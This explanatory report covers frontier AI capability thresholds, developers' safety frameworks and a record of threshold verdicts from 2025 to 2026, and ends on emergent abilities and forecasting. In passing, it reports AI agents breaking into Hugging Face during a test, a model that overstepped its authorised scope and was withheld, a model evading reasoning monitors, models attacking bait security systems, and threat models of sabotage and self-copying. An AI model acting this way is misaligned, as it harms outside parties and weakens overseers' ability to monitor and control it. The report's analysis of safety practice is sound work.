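# Repeated decisions about dangerous capability thresholds in frontier AI development

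## What a capability threshold is and which decisions depend on it

A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which a developer considers an AI model dangerous without stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or uncontrolled action by the model, such as filters on its answers, monitoring of its behaviour, limits on who may use it, and security for its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run on other machines). The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are policies that link each threshold to tests, safeguards and decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first of these in late 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates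 AI systems, compares twelve such policies, nine of which have capability thresholds. Publication was voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

Writing down a capability threshold is easier than judging whether a particular model has reached it. Test results are often open to more than one interpretation, and someone has to judge again whenever the model becomes more capable or its developer gives it to new users.

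### From pretraining to general release

Developing a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which a large network learns to predict text and other data over weeks or months of computation. The developer must first decide whether to begin. No model exists yet to test, so the developer must rely on forecasts of the new model's capabilities and on the state of its own defences. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model until January to strengthen its security and its work on alignment, the fit between what a model pursues and what its makers intend (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

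In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The model is already acting on computers while it learns, so the developer decides at this stage whether to continue the run and under what confinement. In September 2026 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. It would like these documents to develop into safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries, but admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

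Developers test a model during training and afterwards. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field, and its value depends on elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. To place a model below a threshold, the developer has to rule the threshold out by showing with enough confidence that the model has not reached it. The developer can err through a false clearance, which places a model below a threshold it has crossed, or a false alarm, which places it above one it has not. Some developers have tried to leave a safety buffer, a margin between the level that triggers action and the level they think dangerous, to cover errors in the tests and progress between them. Such a margin is hard to establish. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold buffer in scaling, and a year later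 Anthropic (2026) recorded, in its running account of changes to the policy, that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish that margin and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

Next, the developer decides on internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model for its own work. It may precede a public release or happen without one, and outsiders may never hear of it. For some dangers, it matters more than release. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic judges that, in the near term, sabotage by a misaligned model is most plausible inside AI companies, where a model could influence both the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. The developer therefore has to decide which employees may use the model, with what tools, and under whose supervision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process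 that precedes internal deployment.

Release can happen in steps too. In a limited release, the developer gives access to chosen customers or testers, sometimes with looser filters for those it has vetted. In a general release, it opens the model to the public. The test results may be the same in both cases, but the chance that someone gets around the safeguards changes with how many people use the model and who they are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, notes that Meta assesses risk separately for closed deployment, limited release and publication of the weights. Once the weights are published, the developer has no practical way to withdraw the model.

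OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Development is less orderly in practice. A company can resume reinforcement learning after a release, and better tools can make a model more capable months after its training ends. The company may therefore need to revisit an earlier verdict at the next stage.

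### Capability, risk and compute

Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with two other limits. One is a training compute threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, compares the company's practices with Californian and European law and depends on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

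Compute is a rough guide to danger. Anthropic's policy gives the example that if developers use three times the computation and their algorithms also become three times as efficient, the effective increase is ninefold. A count of operations would include only the increase in computation. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

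A risk threshold, by contrast, is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. Risk depends not only on the model's capabilities but also on its safeguards, who can access it, and how well society can withstand harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes using the two thresholds in sequence. The developer first asks whether the model has the dangerous capability and, if it does, whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is acceptable. Nuclear engineers can often quantify this kind of risk from historical rates of component failure. The Forum concedes that AI developers mostly cannot, and their wording reflects this. OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase that leaves the acceptable level of risk undefined. Some risk management specialists want developers to state a figure.

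The distinction between capability and risk thresholds is also less clear in practice. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defined one of its levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons partly by the additional expected harm a model would cause "at severe scale". Deciding whether a model has reached that level therefore requires estimating a risk, even though the level counts as a capability threshold.

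### If a model can do this, then that must be in place

In a safety framework, a developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability level, stated safeguards will be in place before the developer goes further. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this if-then structure lets developers avoid spending early on defences against abilities that no model has, while still deciding in advance what must happen when those abilities arrive.

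For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, people with only a basic technical background, so that they can create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021, so a model that merely repeats what a search engine could have found then does not qualify. If a model does qualify, OpenAI must protect it with security controls of a stated standard and have safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders can use it.

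OpenAI tracks three fields in this way, and in each it sets a High and a Critical threshold.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices to create known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole cycle of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the finding and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal |
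| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or yields a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

High means a significant increase in existing dangers, and Critical means a new kind of danger. OpenAI may keep developing a model that has reached High, under suitable security, but may not release it until the safeguards are good enough. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. The reason is clearest in the cyber row, since a model that can break into hardened systems unaided might break into OpenAI's own before anyone outside the company uses it.

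OpenAI's 2025 text doesn't specify the safeguards for Critical capability. In all three fields, it requires the company to halt further development until it has worked out what would suffice. A High verdict can therefore delay a launch and a Critical one can stop the training run, so everyone involved has a strong interest in where the thresholds are set. A High verdict can also affect more than release. In cybersecurity it also calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, whereas in self-improvement it calls only for security controls.

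OpenAI labels the second Critical test for self-improvement a lagging indicator, meaning it shows a change only some time after it happens. If it takes several months of fivefold progress to establish that the threshold has been crossed, the systems responsible will have been at work for several months before anyone can be sure.

This version of the framework dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. That July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August OpenAI was revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the 2025 structure more sensible than the previous one but the commitment weak, because the sections on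 safeguards generally leave out how sure OpenAI must be that they work. That criticism seems fair, since an if-then rule with a precise "if" and a vague "then" leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare

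METR compared AI companies' policies and found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some of the policies covered autonomous replication, mass persuasion or deceptive models. The policies differ more in what happens when a model crosses a threshold than in which capabilities they cover.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, dated 8 July 2026, has separate thresholds for known and for novel chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research and development. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could go ahead if it was far enough below the thresholds,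 or if it was above them and the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one careful developer stops while the others carry on. As a result, some of the safeguards Anthropic considers necessary at a threshold are now recommendations. The company can still pause whenever it sees fit, and it has made further commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

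Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and determines the smallest set of capabilities it would need for them. Version 3.1 also adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain fields. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

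Thresholds with similar names can also require quite different levels of capability. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. OpenAI's lagging indicator is a fivefold speed-up sustained for months. A company could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold while falling well short of this indicator. Because Anthropic's threshold includes expected doublings, a developer could also declare it crossed before any existing model has crossed it.

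### Arnold's question

*“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (Arnold, 2023) posed the question central to all these safety frameworks months before the first one appeared. Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon and helps run the discussion forum LessWrong, was examining a plan he associated with OpenAI, among others. Researchers would use weak AI systems to learn how to align stronger ones, keep each system constrained, and increase their power carefully. Arnold thought this could work only if the people in charge asked themselves at every increase in capability, "is the next generation of these AIs safe to run?" An indefinite pause would also have to be a real possibility each time, which he expected organisations to find very hard.

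His question covers more than any capability threshold does. He listed several things that might go wrong, including a model that copies itself onto the internet and gathers resources, AI systems that collude against humanity, a gradual decline in which society gets only what it can measure, and simulated minds that suffer. OpenAI tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, it can measure the capability and trace a plausible route from it to severe harm. It would be hard to show that the gradual decline meets these conditions. The threshold result is therefore only one piece of evidence about whether to run a model, since a model under every threshold may still be unwise to run and one over a threshold may be safe enough with good safeguards.

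The question contains three claims, and a person can accept one without the others. The least controversial is that such decisions recur. OpenAI measures its tracked capabilities at each covered deployment, and it wrote in 2025 that it could release better models more often than ever. The number of decisions is still debatable. Anthropic points out that a single analysis might cover a broad category of models, so ten releases need not mean ten separate decisions, and a small update to a weak model hardly raises the question of dangerous capabilities.

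The case that developers decide in real doubt has become much stronger over time. In April 2025 OpenAI could still say that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had judged its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Despite judging the model to be below the threshold, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. A developer in that position may choose a precautionary designation, treating the model as if it had crossed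 the threshold because nobody can show that it has not.

In November, Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI research had been met, based on what it expected from future models. In a document dated one day earlier, it had judged its newest released model to be below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall rate of progress. Under OpenAI's own rules, a Critical verdict can halt development, which is a reason to doubt that developers voice concern about their models to advertise how powerful they are.

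The disagreement is deepest over the remaining claim, that a mistake could be catastrophic. The developers write their thresholds with disasters in mind. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and its idea of catastrophic risk includes existential threats. But a false clearance leads to harm only if the safeguards in place prove inadequate and either someone misuses the model or the model acts dangerously on its own. Each of these conditions may go unmet. Arnold would reply that there are many routes to disaster and that blocking all but one of them is not enough.

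Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI development depends on what developers and governments do, including how carefully they train a model, how they test its safeguards, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He therefore objects to treating AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. His argument is a good reason to distrust any calculation that assigns the same chance of catastrophe to every decision. It offers less reassurance about a particular decision, because a developer that has misjudged what its model can do may also have misjudged which precautions the model needs.

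## How often developers have faced the decision since 2025

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced at least eleven judgements about whether a model had reached a serious capability threshold, nearly all of them alongside a model release. Outsiders know about these judgements mostly from system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that the companies publish with their models. The eleven are only a sample, since other developers with capability thresholds, such as Google DeepMind, face the same question. In the table, CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's thresholds for helping to make known and novel chemical or biological weapons, respectively.

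| Date | Model | Field | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Not enough to place it clearly below the threshold | Undetermined, treated as above | Released with stronger filters and security |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Higher scores, but no definitive evidence that it could help novices | Treated as High | Released with extra safeguards |
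| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Passed all three indicator tests | Treated as High | Released with extra safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Critical not ruled out | Tighter confinement, some work paused |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Critical | Released from 3 September with limits on cyber use |
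| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Chemical and biological weapons | Fell short of replacing rare experts | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not | Filtered version for the public, looser one for vetted users |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Chemical and biological weapons | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | Released with the existing biological safeguards |
| Late October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Cybersecurity | Assessed in an addendum to Astra's system card | Critical | Released on paid plans with Astra's protections |
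| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Cybersecurity | Hundreds of unknown flaws found in widely used software | Critical | Vetted customers only |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Chemical and biological weapons | Saved experts more time, but their plans scored low on feasibility | CB-2 not reached | Filtered version for the public, looser one for vetted users |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, self-improvement | Higher success rate against recent browser flaws, gains on research tasks | Critical, High and High | Released with tighter cyber limits |

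### The first verdicts were precautionary

In 2025, Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Every model before Claude Opus 4 had run under level 2. Level 3 (ASL-3) was designed to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed it. Its rules required the higher level for any model that it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement to 22 May.

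Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be below the threshold, but thought later models were increasingly likely to cross it. It therefore started on the safeguards early, as it explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). One safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that screen conversations as they happen and block a narrow class of information about weapons. Another capped the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under the cap, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it later found Opus 4 to be below the threshold.

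Eight weeks later OpenAI took the same position on ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it would treat the model as High anyway. On one difficult biology benchmark, the agent answered 40% of questions correctly, up from 15% for OpenAI's earlier model o3, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI also described its results as a lower bound, since better prompts or further training might improve them. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who believed that a release without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, praised the classification as an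 example for other developers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating the following month.

OpenAI judged GPT-5-Codex, a model for programming, to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity. It reached the same verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* records the same verdict on the next model in the line. In February 2026, OpenAI could no longer reach that verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex. It had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do it at scale. It had one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

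OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient to show that a model has reached High, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders. The improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was also small on two of the tests. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex failed because it was not consistent enough. On the consistency benchmark, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three of the 102 attempts. The two models were level on the test of finding flaws.

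OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High, but the company said in its own post that it lacked definitive evidence, as Fortune (2026) reported. A count of threshold crossings based on executives' statements would therefore include some that the company never established.

The first four judgements in the table were all precautionary. In each case, the developer had to decide when its tests could no longer confidently rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold, but could not yet confirm that it had. In the Astra case, this period of uncertainty lasted less than four weeks.

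### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September 2026

OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, to be High but not Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI found that its largest versions could find flaws and build pieces of an attack, but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target without help. In early August 2026, internal tests of Astra showed a large advance. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day.

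Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that this was a preliminary finding, not yet a classification. OpenAI still moved Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and began monitoring the model's written reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, including in training. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new rules.

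OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score on a public benchmark is weak evidence because the model may have seen the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers did not yet know about.

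Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran the model's commands on the host computer after the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

This is much better evidence than OpenAI had for its earlier verdicts, though OpenAI still had to extrapolate. Its explanation of the rating follows the first of its two alternative tests for Critical, which is working attacks on "many" hardened systems, but the expert assessments it described covered one browser and one operating system. The inference seems reasonable because browsers are among the most heavily defended programs in ordinary use.

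On the same day, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used classifiers and account monitoring to back up the refusals. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left nearby security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

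OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company conceded the restriction would also hinder some legitimate security work. The general release began on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after the first warning.

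By the time OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical, it considered the necessary safeguards finished, so the rule that halts development at Critical did not stop any work. A supporter of the process would say that the August warning was effective, because the company tightened its controls and delayed parts of the work before it had decided whether Astra was Critical. A critic would say that a developer that chooses when to declare a model Critical can wait until the declaration no longer forces it to halt. OpenAI did gather substantial new evidence in August, which favours the supporter's interpretation, but the rule as written would also allow a developer to delay its declaration to avoid a halt.

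OpenAI relied partly on monitoring Astra's written reasoning when it decided to release the model, but the launch documents also contained a result that weakens this safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that Astra overstepped safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

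### GPT-6.1 Astra and the other gate

OpenAI had planned to release an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

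The capability rating cannot explain this decision, because OpenAI had already released one model rated Critical and went on to release others. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on alignment. The rating measures what a model can do, so it would be the same whether the model respected its authorised limits or ignored them. Under OpenAI's framework, conduct matters in the "then" part of the if-then rule, where the company assesses whether its safeguards are sufficient.

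OpenAI's decision to withhold a model is also the clearest refusal in the record, but that model had failed a test other than a capability threshold. Every model in the table reached users in some form. Someone who looked only at capability thresholds would conclude that they had shaped releases without preventing any, and would miss OpenAI's refusal.

### The same verdicts again in October and November

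In late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives OpenAI's example of its use, which is reading invoices and entering them into accounting software. OpenAI rated the model Critical, eight weeks after first giving any of its models that rating. It kept Astra's protections and made the model available on ChatGPT's paid plans.

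GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has the same Critical rating but a different purpose, which is to find and exploit software flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI used it to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Only selected customers approved for advanced security work received access. Because the two models share a rating but differ in access and filters, outsiders can no longer tell from the rating alone how dangerous a release is.

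OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covers two models, Astra and the lighter Sol. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both models are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. On recent flaws in Chrome and V8, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In tests by the security firm Irregular, however, no model successfully attacked a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

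GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that reaches the High threshold for self-improvement. The next threshold to be crossed may be Critical in biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it has begun to prepare for this. He doubts that the present models deserve that rating but isn't sure. One outside evaluator found large improvements in the models' biology capabilities, while another found a mixture of gains and losses.

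Anthropic assessed three models against its CB-2 threshold in ten weeks and concluded each time that the model had not reached it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that a model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. It concludes, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about the new model, largely because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that Anthropic thought kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

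Comparing a new model with the last one saves effort and is sensible for a small upgrade, but it carries forward any error in the earlier assessment. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, finding that Opus 5.5 is much the same does not correct the mistake.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the next upgrade to 9 November. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable so the public can use it. For this assessment, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific tasks, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

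In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear which result would have changed the verdict. Each model improves on the last by a step that looks too small to matter, and he is not convinced that the method will catch the step that does matter. His complaint has some force, because the estimate of time saved nearly doubled between two releases without changing the answer. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also includes revisions to the thresholds for novel weapons and for AI research, so models that received the same verdict may not have been judged against the same threshold.

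### How many decisions a year

In the sixteen months from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2, OpenAI decided how its dangerous capability thresholds applied to at least eleven models or families of models, or roughly eight a year: ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, four Codex models, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2. The true number is higher, because this count omits models such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Counting every safety document, however, would overstate the number. At one point in November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent cards and updates, including one for an image generator and one for a classifier that detects images of child abuse, neither of which raises the threshold question in the way a new frontier model does.

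The pace rose in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI made four of these releases in eleven weeks and Anthropic made three in ten weeks. At that rate, each company would make between ten and twenty a year, but eleven weeks is a short time to extrapolate from, and companies tend to bunch their launches.

Counting releases also misses decisions that the public doesn't see. OpenAI reviews a model before internal use and again before release, so eight releases imply at least sixteen reviews, and it may also review models it never releases. Some decisions come before a model is trained. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and said it might extend the delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* article, so the company faces the same choice again in January.

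Most of these decisions are not close, so the burden is better measured by how often a developer admitted real doubt about a threshold. OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex and, in August, Astra. Anthropic did so for Opus 4, for Opus 4.6 on AI research in February 2026, for Mythos 5.1 on CB-2, and on AI research again in November. Each company therefore admitted doubt four times in about a year and a half, or roughly three times a year. This count depends on how candid the companies are, and it leaves out any crossing that a developer overlooked.

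A developer at the frontier makes roughly eight to twenty release decisions a year, of which perhaps three are hard. The number should fall if progress slows or if developers assess families of models together. It rises each time models approach a threshold in a new field, as they did with self-improvement in 2026.

### The objection that the decisions were routine

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still find them unremarkable. Most verdicts repeated an earlier one, the developers added safeguards wherever they were unsure, and no known catastrophe followed from any release in the table. On this view, frontier developers are doing ordinary quality control, as makers of other hazardous products do, and it is wrong to call each launch a gamble with disaster.

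Much of this is right. Once OpenAI had treated one model as High in biology, treating the next one the same way took little thought. Caution also has drawbacks. Infobae notes that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, because OpenAI tightened its default limits. A developer that treated every small update as a possible catastrophe would hinder defenders in the same way for very little gain.

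But even when developers repeat a verdict about capability, they still have to decide whether the safeguards work. GPT-6.2 resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor in early testing, and OpenAI had to adjust the model's refusals before release. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5.2, by contrast, blocked about 55% fewer requests than those for Fable 5.1. Anthropic maintains that the protection is as robust as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That may well be true, but someone had to check it separately, because the CB-1 verdict covered only capability.

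The absence of catastrophe is limited evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that developers had made thirty such releases, each with the same independent chance of disaster. If that chance were 10%, the probability of no disaster would be about 4%. If it were 3%, the probability would be about 40%. The record therefore counts against the most alarming estimates, but it is only weak evidence against a risk of a few per cent per release, which would still be enormous for an event that kills thousands of people. It is even weaker evidence about whether the precautionary verdicts were correct. There may have been no harm because Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were below their thresholds, because the safeguards worked, or because nobody capable made a serious attempt.

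The record also includes harm. In July 2026, before OpenAI had designated any model Critical, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in which the company's production safeguards were off. A list of releases would not have included the decision to run that test without them.

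## Forecasting a crossing before a model is trained

Before pretraining starts, a developer knows how much computation it plans to use, what data it has and how its earlier models performed. From this it can predict the new model's loss very well. The loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Capability thresholds, however, concern abilities such as breaking into a defended network or coaching a novice through making a pathogen. These are much harder to predict, and researchers disagree about how much harder.

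### Loss and skills

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts the result of a large one. For loss, it is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the loss by the same factor, somewhat below one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves for loss span more than seven orders of magnitude. A company can therefore spend a small part of its budget on trial runs and learn roughly what loss the full run will reach.

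A model's loss is an average over all kinds of text. It can fall because the model got better at grammar, French or football results, and developers can't tell from the lower figure which skills improved. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that the relation between loss and a given skill is not always predictable, and that a skill can even get worse as the loss improves. But models trained on the same mixture of data had similar skills at the same loss, even when their architectures differed. A developer can therefore learn a good deal from its earlier models if it keeps its data mixture fixed, though they become less useful as a guide if it changes the mixture, for instance by adding much more biology.

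### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which a skill seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training reached about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, when their scores rose sharply. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, the rise came at about 10²³ operations, so Google could not have predicted it from the GPT-3 threshold. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with thirty to fifty times as much computation did far better.

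If dangerous skills arrived like this, a developer might get no warning from its smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics that give an answer either full marks or nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the same answers improved steadily with model size. They also added more test questions and found that the small models had been scoring above chance, at rates too low for the original tests to detect. They could also create "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

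Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility, but considered it at best an incomplete explanation. Later evidence partly supports them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored MMLU and a second exam, C-Eval, with two continuous metrics, including the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a tipping point, and then improved. This helps with forecasting because developers can predict the loss, but they learn where the tipping point for a skill lies only once some model has passed it.

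### A task of twenty steps

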